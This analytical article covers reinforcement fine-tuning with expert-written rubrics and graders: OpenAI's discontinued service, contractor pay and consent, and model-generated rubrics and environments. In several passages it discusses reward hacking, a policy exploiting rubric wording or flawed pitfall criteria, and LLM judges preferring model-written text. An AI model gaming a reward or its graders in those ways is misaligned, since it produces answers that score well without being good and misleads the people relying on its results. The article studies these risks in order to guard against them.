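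An expert could also catch problems in the training data that an engineer might miss. One sample question is whether the company has had an outside security audit in the past year. The reference explanation is that the policy doesn't mention audits, only compliance with SOC 2 and another standard. But a SOC 2 report comes from an outside audit. "Needs review" may still be the right label, since the policy gives no date, but the explanation would teach the model to overlook something any security officer knows.

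A more basic problem is that the sample tasks contain only the customer's question. The judge gets the company's policy, but the model in training does not. OpenAI's test is whether experts agree when they have only the information the model has. The example would fail it, because no expert could tell from the question alone whether an unfamiliar company has a security team. OpenAI warns that its sample data is only illustrative, but a tool that showed experts what the model is given would make such a gap obvious.

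Other traps are invisible to anyone who doesn't know the software. The string check distinguishes capital letters from small ones, so "Needs review" would score zero against "needs review". The specification for the model's output doesn't prevent this, since it requires only that the label be text. The work divides roughly as follows:

| Part of the set-up | Could a security officer handle it? |
|---|---|
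| The company's policy, the scoring scale and the scored samples | Yes, they are in ordinary English |
| The correct labels and explanations | Yes, though someone has to put them into the required file format |
| The formula that combines the scores | Yes, with a few worked examples |
| The string check | Perhaps, but not its sensitivity to capital letters |
| The output specification and the request that starts training | No, although a web dashboard replaced some of the code |

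OpenAI (2025) wrote a longer guide, based on a medical example, for developers and machine-learning practitioners who already knew its programming interfaces. The company didn't claim to have built a tool for security officers. Training also cost $100 per hour, and 100 to 700 times as much as supervised fine-tuning, according to *Is OpenAI's Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) Worth It?* by the software company TensorZero. TensorZero's tests on data extraction, coding and customer service had mixed results.

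### Whose judgement counts when experts disagree

OpenAI's requirement that experts agree limits who can author the training and for which tasks. Its *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* advises users to rewrite the prompt, add context or split up the task if two careful people often disagree about the answer. For work such as assigning medical codes, it calls for a detailed labelling scheme that experts have agreed on. Agreement matters because the training updates partly cancel out if one expert's cases reward an answer that another's penalise.

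Simard and colleagues avoid disagreement among experts by giving each concept a single owner, who can mark ambiguous examples as "don't care". Pinhanez instead imagined whole communities of experts teaching one system, and thought this would be most valuable in health, law and science because experts in those fields often disagree. The system would have to represent the conflicting views instead of hiding them, which is hard to do with a single number per rollout.

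Better software would solve only part of the problem, because experts sometimes disagree. If two claims handlers disagree about whether a slow leak that suddenly bursts is covered, the insurer has to decide which reading of the policy to apply. But whoever writes the grader makes that decision, perhaps without realising it. Having one expert write the training therefore seems best suited to work where one person's judgement is already final, or where the profession largely agrees.

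### The end of OpenAI's service

OpenAI is closing the platform in stages. On 7 May 2026, it stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never used fine-tuning. On 2 July, it excluded those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. The evals product, which let users examine how a grader had scored individual answers, was due to shut on 30 November 2026.

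The January date matters little for reinforcement fine-tuning because the public guide lists only o4-mini as supported, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for both o4-mini and the versions that customers had trained. A few customers could also train GPT-5 in a private preview, but OpenAI plans to retire GPT-5 on 11 December. Fine-tuned versions are shut down with the model they are based on, so customers keep only the text of their graders and tasks.

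The announcement gives no reason. A customer who quoted OpenAI's email in the forum post *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability* guessed that the company wanted to save money.

Most of the other options require more technical skill. In April 2026, Microsoft's Foundry service still offered OpenAI's method on o4-mini, with GPT-5 in private preview, and its graders had the same structure as OpenAI's. Tinker, which the American company Thinking Machines Lab launched in October 2025, runs the hardware, but users write the training procedure in Python. Open-source toolkits such as OpenEnv and Verifiers, which package environments for training, are also for programmers. Now that OpenAI's dashboard is gone, a claims handler who wants to write a reward probably needs an engineer more than they did a year ago.

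### Whether a prompt would do instead

The security example suggests that the company could skip the training if GPT-4o can score answers because its prompt contains the policy, the scale and the samples. It would be simpler to give the same material to the model that answers customers. On this view, experts should leave the model's parameters to the company that made it and put their knowledge into written instructions and tools, such as a searchable copy of the contract or a program that checks whether a claim falls within the period of cover.

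Much of the case for prompting comes from machine teaching. An expert can write a prompt in their own language and see the effect of a change in seconds, and colleagues can read the prompt. It usually works with the next model too, perhaps after some editing, which makes prompting the closest thing so far to the universal teaching language that Simard and colleagues wanted. A customer who lost a fine-tuned o4-mini in October could use their prompts with another model the same day. A badly worded prompt is also less dangerous than a badly worded rubric, because no training process rewards the model for exploiting the prompt's wording.

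The usual reply is that experts can't write down everything they know. Simard and colleagues write that people who label examples don't know which program is running in their heads, and that if they did, they could give it to the machine directly and wouldn't need machine learning. Similarly, the software blog youngju.dev (2026) recommends prompts for wording, tone and small adjustments, and training for tasks that are "hard to specify in prose but easy to score".

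That reply is convincing when the reward comes from recorded decisions. An insurer's files may reflect years of good judgement that no claims handler could explain, and training can extract some of it. The reply is much less convincing when the reward comes from a written rubric, because a rubric contains only what the expert has managed to put into words, and the same words could go in a prompt instead.

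A better argument for training with rubrics is that a model given the standard may still not meet it. With the handler's full instructions, a model might write only one letter in ten that applies the right clause and doesn't promise payment. Training can make such letters typical. The trained model may also work with shorter instructions, which saves money if it writes thousands of letters a day.

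Only experiments can show how often training beats a good prompt containing the same expert material, and many comparisons leave out the prompt. TensorZero compared reinforcement fine-tuning with the untrained model and with supervised fine-tuning. Gunjal and colleagues' main HealthBench results also compare ways of training. Ye and Benton, whose experiment comes up later, did include automatic prompt optimisation as a baseline.

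An expert can roughly check whether their own task needs training before paying for any. OpenAI advises users to run the grader on the untrained model first. The claims handler could do this twice, once with a bare request for a letter and once with the whole rubric in the prompt. If the second set of letters scores close to the maximum, and the handler agrees that they are good, the insurer doesn't need to train a model.

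## The view that experts should judge and engineers should build

Much of the expert knowledge that AI companies buy comes from people who never work with the training software. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes the usual division of labour. Software engineers build the environments. Doctors, lawyers and finance professionals, usually on contract for at least three months, design tasks, write the expected solutions, specify what deserves a reward and sometimes grade the model's answers. "Judging" therefore includes writing criteria in ordinary language. The engineers control the environment, the training run and the software that applies the criteria.

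The first argument for this arrangement is that it saves the expert's time. A claims handler who is learning to format a JSON file isn't using the knowledge they were hired for, and their hours can be expensive. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that rate for civil rights attorneys. Graders are also easy to get wrong for reasons unrelated to insurance. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a task, and one founder said it takes "many many iterations" to achieve. Someone who has reviewed hundreds of other people's tasks might think to check whether the model can find the answer in a forgotten folder, but a claims handler probably wouldn't.

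Mistakes are costly, too. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assume that a model makes 64 attempts at a task, that each attempt takes 500,000 tokens, and that a million tokens cost $15. Using the task once then costs $480 in computing, and using it five times costs $2,400, so it makes little sense to save a few hundred dollars on writing it. Their company, Mechanize, sells such tasks and so has an interest in this conclusion. The argument also doesn't favour hiring experts by the hour. Erdil and his colleagues predicted that laboratories would move away from cheap contractors towards full-time domain experts who spend months on the work. But Mechanize specialises in software engineering, where the domain expert and the engineer are the same person.

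The better argument for having experts judge and engineers build is that building a robust grader is a separate skill, which most experts have no reason to learn. The scarcity of experts is a weaker argument. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts "isn't that hard", and good engineers are scarce too. Anthropic's job notice *Research Engineer, Environment Scaling* offers $350,000 to $850,000 for someone to design rewards and manage suppliers. Simard and colleagues used the shortage of engineers to argue for the opposite arrangement.

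### One task, from expert to laboratory

AI companies rarely publish details of how they produce training tasks, but *Xpertbench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research team, documents a similar process for 1,346 professional tasks. These tasks have the same parts as training tasks, though they are used to test models. The claim for the ruined kitchen floor would go through roughly these steps.

The handler first has to qualify. ByteDance required experts to have at least three years of practical experience, pass an examination on the subject, and complete a trial task that a senior colleague reviewed. The handler then writes the real task, including the situation, the background documents, the work to deliver and a reference answer. ByteDance trained its experts to write professional tasks, such as replying to a particular customer whose file is messy, rather than examination questions such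 as "Does this contract cover slow leaks?" Each expert could submit at most three tasks, which kept the collection varied.

A language model then drafted a rubric from the task and the reference answer, and an expert rewrote the draft into criteria that a reader could mark true or false. Most tasks had 15 to 40 criteria. The expert labelled each one essential, important or optional and gave it a weight from 1 to 10. A second expert in the same field checked every criterion and sent back faulty ones until none remained. Senior experts then spot-checked about 30% of the tasks.

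Training tasks may also go through what people in the industry call a *blind solve*, in which a second handler attempts the task without seeing the reference answer. As one founder explained to Barber and Denain, a task that the model never solves may be impossible, and a successful blind solve rules that out. A blind solve also catches tasks that depend on something only the first handler knows, such as a date mentioned in a phone call. It could also test the rubric. If colleagues think the second handler's letter is excellent but it scores 0.5 on the rubric, the rubric needs work.

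The supplier then delivers the task to the laboratory. Another job notice, Anthropic's *Full Stack Software Engineer, Reinforcement Learning*, mentions interfaces that outside companies use to submit and revise environments, and automatic checks of their correctness and difficulty before they enter production training. The handler has usually finished working on the task by then.

Experts can experience the process quite differently. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", describes a writer, under the pseudonym Katya, who had lost her content marketing work to AI. An AI interviewer named Melvin screened her for Mercor, a company that supplies professionals to AI laboratories. She joined several hundred people writing questions, ideal answers and detailed lists of criteria. Each task took hours and then went to other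 workers for review. Managers never told her whose model the work was for or what the project was meant to achieve. They paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. If one of her criteria later caused problems in training, an engineer probably could not have asked her what she meant by it.

### Prices and quality control

Barber and Denain spoke to nine people and received written answers from nine more. All 18 worked at companies that build environments or at AI laboratories, so the complaints about managing experts come from the managers. They gave these prices, apart from the figure for a simple website, which comes from Kourabi and Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis:

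| Purchase | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| An unusually complex software task | Up to about $20,000, but rarely |
| A copy of a simple website to practise on | About $20,000 |
| A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| A supplier's contract | Often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Exclusive use of tasks or environments | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

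At $400 an hour, even a $2,000 task pays for only five hours of an expert's time, before the supplier takes its share. Careful work can take much longer. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a set of 2,500 Chinese medical cases for testing models, estimates that writing a case takes 8 to 16 hours of a physician's time and reviewing it takes another 2 to 4. Writing, reviewing and revising all the cases and their criteria cost about 1.6 million yuan. Given the mix of easy and hard cases, that is roughly 40 to 46 yuan (about $6) per hour, so either the estimates are wrong or the physicians were paid very little.

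The interviewees thought the hardest part was maintaining quality as the number of tasks grew. A researcher at one of the newer laboratories worried about how to motivate contractors and how to tell whether they were using language models to do the work. The line between using a model's help and leaving the work to it is not very clear, since in ByteDance's process a model writes the first draft of the rubric. An expert who approves that draft without reading it is not doing the job, but may submit a file similar to one from an expert who improved it.

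Writing a good task also takes more than professional judgement. The interviewees wanted people who know how customers use AI products and have used the newest models a lot. One of them thought that a very heavy user of a coding assistant might be better than an AI researcher at finding the limits of what models can do. A claims handler with 20 years' experience who has never used a chatbot might well write tasks that the model already solves every time.

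### What laboratories build for experts

Anthropic and OpenAI are both building their own tools for collecting expert knowledge. Their job notices describe plans more than finished products, but they indicate who each tool is for. Anthropic's *Software Engineer, RL Data* lists two sample projects that would help experts directly. One would let a busy expert review a task in under five minutes, and the other would cut the time from a rough idea to an approved task from days to hours. Anthropic's *Staff+ Software Engineer, RL Data Platform* covers interfaces that send a model's outputs to annotators, domain experts and researchers, and return their feedback for training. OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Research* describes similar systems for feedback and labelling. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI processes its contractors' work through a private platform, Feather.

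An expert can notice in five minutes that a task relies on the wrong clause of a contract, but probably can't check a long rubric in that time. With 15 to 40 criteria, the expert would have about 8 to 20 seconds for each, even without reading the task.

Anthropic's full-stack notice describes dashboards for researchers that show reward hacking and the progress of a training run. A later version of the notice describes distilling the knowledge of "thousands of human experts" in a loop that takes hours or days, but it puts the engineer in that loop. An expert who only fills in forms still can't see what their changes do. Engineers could fix much of this without asking experts to build anything, for instance by showing the handler eight letters from before and after a change to the rubric. Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle than software. Barber and Denain heard that laboratories bring this work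 in-house partly to keep their training priorities confidential, and an employee can see results that a contractor can't.

### HealthBench and its 262 physicians

HealthBench, the OpenAI test that Gunjal and colleagues used in their medical experiment, is a large example of experts supplying the judgement while others build the system. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries. According to *ClinConsensus*, they wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, typically 11 for each. Each criterion adds points for a good feature of an answer or subtracts them for a bad one.

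The physicians' control was mostly over these criteria. Language models generated most of the conversations, and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, graded the answers. The scoring formula adds up the points, so several small merits can make up for a serious fault. *ClinConsensus* instead gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10 of its 30 criteria. Its team used physicians' assessments to set that threshold, so experts can evidently help choose a formula without programming it. The grader can also change after the experts have finished their work. The British government's software for running *HealthBench* uses the smaller GPT-4o mini as the grader unless the user picks another model.

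OpenAI compared its grader, GPT-4.1, with physicians, who made 60,896 judgements about whether answers met 34 widely applicable criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as often as they agreed with each other. It is therefore a reasonable substitute for a randomly chosen physician, but it can't show which physician was right when they disagreed. The physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on borderline ones. This is partly true by definition, because the measure of quality came from the same votes, but it is a problem for reinforcement learning, which depends on ranking borderline answers.

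Some of the disagreement may be avoidable. The odds of disagreement were more than twice as high when a conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, whereas genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. Whoever prepares the tasks could supply the missing facts, but the gain would probably be modest because these problems explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. *GAPS* (2025), which proposes generating medical criteria automatically from guidelines, criticizes HealthBench for not explaining why one criterion is worth more than another or linking criteria to medical evidence. The criticism seems fair regardless of the merits of automatic generation, because an engineer can't safely repair a criterion without knowing the reason for it.

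OpenAI's later test, HealthBench Professional, has far fewer cases and more review. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports that it contains 525 cases, and OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026) reports that at least three physicians assessed every example over three phases. The test also adjusts scores for answer length, which can affect automated grading.

OpenAI reported at the original launch that its latest models outperformed doctors on the test, a result that favours using experts as judges. If doctors can set a standard that their own written answers don't meet, a model trained to copy those answers would miss part of what they know. But some of the models' lead could come from the length of their answers.

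### Twelve weeks with a chatbot team

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes such a collaboration. One of the researchers joined a team at an American university that was building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The team had three developers, and the experts were consultants from the university's teaching centre. Over 12 weeks in 2025, the researcher observed 70.8 hours of work, read the team's messages, and interviewed developers and experts. The team used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, so the study can't show what happens when a policy learns to exploit experts' criteria.

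The researchers identified four practices, each of which began with a shortage of time or data. First, the developers worked around the lack of recorded consultations. Recording real ones would have threatened the trust between consultants and lecturers, and four staged conversations produced too little usable material, so the developers built a chatbot that played a lecturer asking for advice. 18 experts typed replies to it in more than 130 conversations. Second, because these were still too few for fine-tuning, the developers generated 1,000 synthetic conversations modelled on them. They had no time to evaluate the synthetic conversations directly before training on them.

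The third practice was writing criteria with the experts. The developers drafted criteria for an LLM judge, then held three 90-minute workshops with two experts each. The experts found the task confusing and kept thinking about what they wanted from the chatbot instead of assessing the judge's criteria. One said that it took a while "to figure out what we were actually doing". They noticed where the judge's scores differed from their own, but they made only minor changes because they couldn't edit a criterion and immediately see the new score, a feature one expert asked for. Some of the trouble with criteria may therefore have come from the tools and the short sessions rather than from an inability to state a standard.

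Finally, the team used experts, developers and the LLM judge to evaluate the chatbot. The experts started rating conversations and explaining their ratings, but this was too tedious. The developers took over because they thought the workshops had given them a fair idea of how the experts would judge. They then adjusted the LLM judge's instructions until its rankings were closer to the experts' rankings and their own, which meant the judge was partly fitted to the developers' impression of the experts' standards.

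The developers also used the scores to decide which criteria mattered. If nearly every answer got full marks on one, the technical lead considered it possibly unimportant and tried another. That makes sense for comparing two chatbots, but would be risky in reinforcement learning. For example, every letter from the untrained policy might avoid promising payment too early. The criterion then wouldn't affect the first update, but if it were removed, the policy could later learn to make such promises if they raised its score on another criterion.

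Experts got tired even when they could work at their own pace for hourly pay. One expert could manage only two or three simulated conversations at a time because the questions became repetitive, and suggested speaking instead of typing. The study covers one small team at one institution, and its experts had unusual reasons to be helpful, since they knew the developers and wanted a good tool for their colleagues. Contractors working for an anonymous client may well have less patience.

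### Pay, consent and ownership

Pay for expert work varies widely. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* listed typical advertised rates in law, medicine and finance ranging from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another, for roles open to people in the United States. The jobs themselves may be quite different. It's also hard to predict income from an hourly rate when a project can disappear within days, as Katya's did. She had been counting on the money for a deposit on a flat. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. People in that position can't easily turn down work just because the client won't explain its purpose.

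The teaching consultants had mixed feelings about sharing their knowledge. One told the researchers, "I'm giving it all my tips and tricks", even though the system was meant to take over the job. The consultants trusted their university and said they would have been less comfortable helping a commercial project. Their advice became harder to trace back to them as it was turned into synthetic conversations and a fine-tuned model.

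Experts' knowledge can also be used for a purpose other than the one they gave it for. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* quotes a researcher who welcomed HealthBench's release as an open dataset. Because the dataset was open, Gunjal and colleagues could turn its criteria for testing models into rewards for training them. The experiment was useful, but a physician who agrees to help test a model hasn't obviously agreed to help train one.

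Szymanski and colleagues recommend that consent forms state whether experts' contributions will go into training, evaluation or a finished product. They also suggest licences that limit use, for example to one organisation. They propose recognising experts through authorship or shared rights, and giving them regular opportunities to review how developers have used their work.

A company might answer that this is ordinary paid work. An insurer normally owns the training manual that a claims handler writes for it, and nobody expects royalties when new employees read it. The comparison is reasonable on ownership, but the handler knows which insurer the manual is for, and Katya did not know whose model she was helping to train.

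It is also unclear how much of their knowledge experts have the right to license. The handler learned from colleagues and from thousands of customers' claims, and those customers have a stronger interest in keeping their files private than the handler has in owning a rule about leaks. The teaching centre protected its clients' privacy by declining to have consultations recorded, and the expert's consent alone wouldn't have been enough to record them.

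Royalties would be hard to calculate because no one can easily work out how much a single rubric contributed to a trained model. Paying for each use of a task would be simpler, because a supplier can record who wrote it and which customers bought it. Customers already pay extra to control use by buying exclusive tasks, but that money goes to the supplier first. Experts could negotiate for a share of it. They could also ask whether their work will train a model or only test one, which a laboratory can usually answer without revealing the rest of its plans.

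## The view that models should write the criteria and the environments

Licences and royalties would matter less if experts wrote few of the tasks. Supporters of automation think language models should write the criteria and build the environments, partly because training uses so many of them. In *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) estimates that current training uses about a million environments. Reflection AI's Beam model went through more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks. Even with one task per environment, the tasks for a million environments would cost between $200 million and $2 billion at the prices Barber and Denain found. If each task took ten hours, the minimum for the Chinese medical cases, the work would take 5,000 people a year.

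The biggest AI companies could pay that once, but they would have to keep paying, because the policy learns nothing more from a task it always solves.

Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) describes a model for office work, trained only on tasks and rubrics that other models wrote for finance, law, consulting and operations. The company argues that experts can write clear tasks but can't produce enough variety at a consistent quality, and that experts' rubrics often reject answers a colleague would accept. It also decided against using records of real requests, because these can be ambiguous. Someone who asks for the margins of the top ten medical technology companies may mean the top ten by revenue, and a rubric built on that assumption would penalise a good ranking by market value. The trained model beat its starting point by an average of 4.1 points on six tests, which shows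 that synthetic tasks can help, but not that they are as good as tasks from experts.

Another argument for automation is that training has already given models domain knowledge from textbooks, guidelines, court decisions and many letters. For example, nobody has to specify that an insurer shouldn't promise payment before inspecting the damage. Researchers can test how far this knowledge goes by having one model write the criteria and seeing what another model learns from them.

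### From a reference answer to a reward

Gunjal and colleagues ran the medical experiment on physicians' rubrics as a side test, and their main training data contained no criteria from physicians. They collected about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions, each with a reference answer. An OpenAI model used each question and its reference answer to write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, labelling each one "essential", "important", "optional" or "pitfall" (a mistake to avoid). The researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, respectively. As with the claims letter, the reward is the weight of the criteria that an answer meets, divided by the total weight.

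In one of the published examples, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. According to the reference answer, a full correction would take 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but doctors should start with about 150 because correcting too quickly is risky. The table below scores two invented answers on shortened versions of the model's seven criteria, with 1 for met and 0 for missed. Answer A calculates the 780 mEq and recommends giving all of it. Answer B recommends 150 mEq and explains the risk, but doesn't show the calculation.

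| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the dose formula | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Shows each step, then adjusts the dose for safety | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Interprets the blood result as severe | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
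| Warns about correcting too quickly | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | **1.7 / 5.3 = 0.32** | **2.6 / 5.3 = 0.49** |

Answer A recommends five times the reference dose and still earns about two-thirds of answer B's reward. If the other answers in its group scored lower, training would make the model more likely to give answer A.

The wording of the last criterion is another problem. The formula awards points for meeting a pitfall criterion, which assumes that the criterion describes something good. The model instead described a fault, "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection". It gave this criterion a weight of −1, which would penalize the fault, but the formula uses only positive weights. Unless the software reverses the wording, an answer earns points for leaving out the warning.

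Training on rubrics like this one still worked. In the best version, the judge gave an overall rating instead of using the formula, and the trained model scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than one trained with a judge that had no rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science, the gain was 7%. That gain is smaller but in some ways more convincing, because the test isn't scored with a rubric. A generic checklist for all questions did worse than a separate rubric for each one.

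### When the model plays the expert

Without a reference answer, the model writing the rubrics has to supply the medical knowledge itself. In the earlier comparison, this lowered the HealthBench score by about four points, but only one model, o3-mini, wrote the rubrics. When GPT-4o wrote them unaided, the trained model scored 34.2%, close to the 34.8% from training with the physicians' rubrics. Rubrics from a seven-billion-parameter model, the same size as the policy, led to a score of 31.9%, while training with a judge that had no rubric led to 23.9%.

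Differences of a point or so probably mean little, since Gunjal and colleagues report both 35.9% and 37.2% for what looks like the same set-up. But the eight points that the small model's rubrics added are unlikely to be due to chance. Much of the benefit seems to come from having a checklist for the particular question, whoever wrote it. This supports automating the work and slightly weakens the case for paying physicians to write criteria.

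The policy did no worse when the researchers removed the pitfalls from the model-written rubrics, and slightly better when they removed the importance labels. They suspect that the pitfalls were too vague, because predicting the likely mistakes "often demands human intuition and domain expertise". If so, an expert with an hour to spare might help more by listing common mistakes than by writing whole rubrics.

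The reference answers are also not purely expert work. They came from existing collections, and the researchers say such answers are written by experts or stronger models. An insurer that used reference letters written by a chatbot would be training its model on what another model wrote about insurance.

### Criteria inferred from choices

Suppose the claims handler has no reference letters but will say which of two letters is better. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, turn such choices into written criteria without training a reward model.

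The method starts with a single pair of responses, one of which was preferred. A language model compares the two and writes a rubric that might explain the choice. A judge then applies the rubric to the same pair. If the judge picks the wrong response, the model revises the rubric and tries again, up to a fixed number of times. Repeating this for many pairs produces many criteria that overlap and sometimes conflict, so the method selects a small set that covers as wide a range as possible.

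To do this, it turns each criterion into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how much space the chosen vectors span:

C = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²n))

E holds the vectors, n is the number of criteria, I is the identity matrix, and ε sets how finely the measure distinguishes meanings. If the vectors have length 1 and ε = 0.5, the determinant for one criterion is 5. Adding an exact duplicate leaves it at 5, so repeating "don't promise payment early" word for word adds nothing. Adding an unrelated criterion, such as one about listing documents, raises it to 9. The method keeps adding whichever criterion increases C most and stops when the gain becomes too small.

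The process settled after 70 pairs, with about 60 criteria grouped under five headings. An eight-billion-parameter judge using this rubric scored 80.9% on RewardBench2, a test of how well judges recognise the preferred response. A reward model of the same size, trained on 26 million pairs, scored 78.2%.

The comparison makes 70 choices look more powerful than they are. The same judge without any rubric already got about three-quarters right, so most of its ability came from its original training. The choices didn't come from claims handlers, and they concerned general chatbot answers, where a language model's own judgment is a decent guide. The test also used finished responses, whereas a policy in training can drift towards responses that meet the criteria without being good.

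This arrangement would make mistakes easier for an expert to spot, though. The handler could make 70 choices in an afternoon, then read the criteria that supposedly explain them and notice any that were wrong, which isn't possible with the numbers inside a reward model. The method would still lose whatever the handler can't put into words, as Spangher and colleagues' results suggest. *OpenRubrics*, by Liu, Xu and colleagues, also uses models to generate rubrics, but according to Xie and colleagues, its approach needs training on 35,700 synthetic pairs.

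### Environments that models program

Unlike a rubric, which is only text, an environment needs software that runs. In *EnvScaler*, Song, Chang and colleagues (2026) have language models write both this software and the tasks.

A model first reads existing collections of tasks and picks out those that depend on stored records. For each, it describes the workplace the task seems to belong to. A request to reschedule an inspection, for example, implies a claims system with customers, appointments and adjusters. After merging near-duplicates, a model plans the records, rules and tools for each workplace and writes them as a Python program.

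Two more models then test the program. One sends 100 requests, including some that should fail, such as deleting a file that doesn't exist. The other reads the code and the results and decides whether each tool behaved properly. Environments that pass fewer than 85% of these checks are thrown out.

Finally, a model fills the environment with data and writes tasks that fit it. It breaks each task into conditions and writes a small program to check each one against the records at the end of the rollout. The reward is the share of conditions met. For the ruined kitchen floor, the conditions might be that the model being trained has booked an inspection, that the claim's status is "awaiting inspection" and that the system shows no payment. If it books the inspection and pays nothing but doesn't change the status, it earns 0.67. It can take the steps in any order, which is an advantage over graders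 that look for one fixed sequence.

This process produced 191 environments, with an average of 19 tools each, and about 7,000 tasks. Song and colleagues report that Qwen3 models trained on them improved on three tests of multi-step tool use. The tasks also seem to be about the right difficulty for learning, because attempts at the same task differed enough in score for training to reinforce the better ones. On a sample of 50 tasks, an eight-billion-parameter model averaged 58 out of 100 over eight attempts at each task, and 69 when only its best attempt at each was counted.

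No one checks whether a real claims office works this way. The checking model can confirm that a tool does what its plan requires, but a model also wrote the plan. The environments average fewer than five rules each, while an ordinary home insurance contract has more exclusions than that. A model trained in such an environment may learn to use tools well in general, which is what the three tests measure, but it could also learn office procedures that no insurer follows.

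### Tasks that change with the learner

Models can also adjust tasks to suit the policy. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Meta's FAIR laboratory, describes AutoInteract. This system turns programming tasks into conversations in which a simulated user gradually reveals the requirements. A model revises each conversation, up to five times, until a weak model scores at most 40% on the task and a strong one at least 70%.

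In one case, the user's first message pointed directly to the faulty code, and the weak model scored 67%. The revised version removed that clue but also left out an example file, so the strong model scored only 67%. A further revision restored the file without giving away the solution. The weak model then scored 25% and the strong model 100%, and the system accepted the task.

The table shows average scores on two programming tests, one with ordinary tasks and one with conversations.

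| Training | Smaller model (4 billion parameters) | Larger model (27 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 49.1 |
| Original tasks | 36.9 | 49.6 |
| Tasks revised by AutoInteract | 43.0 | 55.7 |

These gains depended on tests that a computer could run, which most professional work lacks. Each programming task came with such tests, and AutoInteract used them to check answers while revising the tasks. When an LLM judge did the checking instead, the smaller model's average on a wider set of benchmarks fell from 34.0 to 25.0. The model had started at 21.0, so most of the improvement disappeared.

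AutoInteract finishes its revisions before training begins. Li and colleagues also mention SPADE, a 2026 system that keeps changing its environments during training. SPADE uses a measure of regret to train the model that proposes the tasks. Regret usually means the gap between the score a learner achieved and the best score it could have achieved, so a large gap marks a task that is hard but possible. SPADE's measure is based on hints, which presumably means comparing attempts with and without help. As the policy improves, the gap on old tasks closes, and training pushes the proposing model towards new ones. A claims handler who approved the tasks at the start would then no longer know which tasks the policy was being trained on.

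### What a few instructions added

Li and colleagues tested whether people still contribute anything when a model builds the tasks. Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, had to create sets of ten difficult tasks for AI research assistants and improve them over ten rounds. Other models attempted the tasks, and an LLM judge rejected faulty ones. A set counted as harder if the models attempting it scored lower.

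When Muse Spark worked alone, its tasks were too easy, and it scored 90 out of 100 on its own best set. In another run, a person told it in one sentence to test whether an author's reply resolves a reviewer's criticism, but this barely helped, and it scored 84. With a detailed specification and selected source material, its score fell to 44. On a different subject, the work stalled after five rounds. A person then gave three specific instructions about how to build the tasks, and the score dropped to 64, compared with 88 when the model continued alone.

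The experiment is small, with one run for most settings, and it produced tests rather than training tasks. The unaided model also chose its own subject, which may explain part of the difference. The advisers were AI researchers working in their own field, so they count as domain experts here, but they also knew exactly how such tasks work. An expert in another field, such as a claims handler, might not think to ask for "behavioral tests". Still, a page of specific guidance and some good documents helped much more than a statement of what the tasks were for, and nobody had to write the tasks by hand.

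### Judges that preferred the model's writing

The same report contains the strongest evidence that models can misjudge expert work, in a part Meta first published in September 2026. The researchers took computer science papers, removed one section from each, such as the abstract or the introduction, and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 served as both writers and judges. The judges preferred the model's section to the published one in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When GPT-5.6 first wrote a rubric for each section, the model's version scored higher every time.

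Those rubrics were long lists of the paper's claims, methods and results. A model's introduction tended to mention everything, so it met more criteria, while the human authors lost points for what they had deliberately left out. A rubric for insurance letters could easily have the same problem. If it listed every relevant fact, it would give a higher score to a letter that recites the contract than to one that tells the customer what to do next.

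Nobody reports asking experts to compare the published sections with those from the two leading models, so the judges may have been right that some of the replacements were better. But other evidence also gives reason to doubt AI judges. In *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?*, AI judges from three companies consistently favoured analyses that followed a structured method, in fields that included hand surgery and defence policy. Four domain experts, who didn't know which analyses were which, were split.

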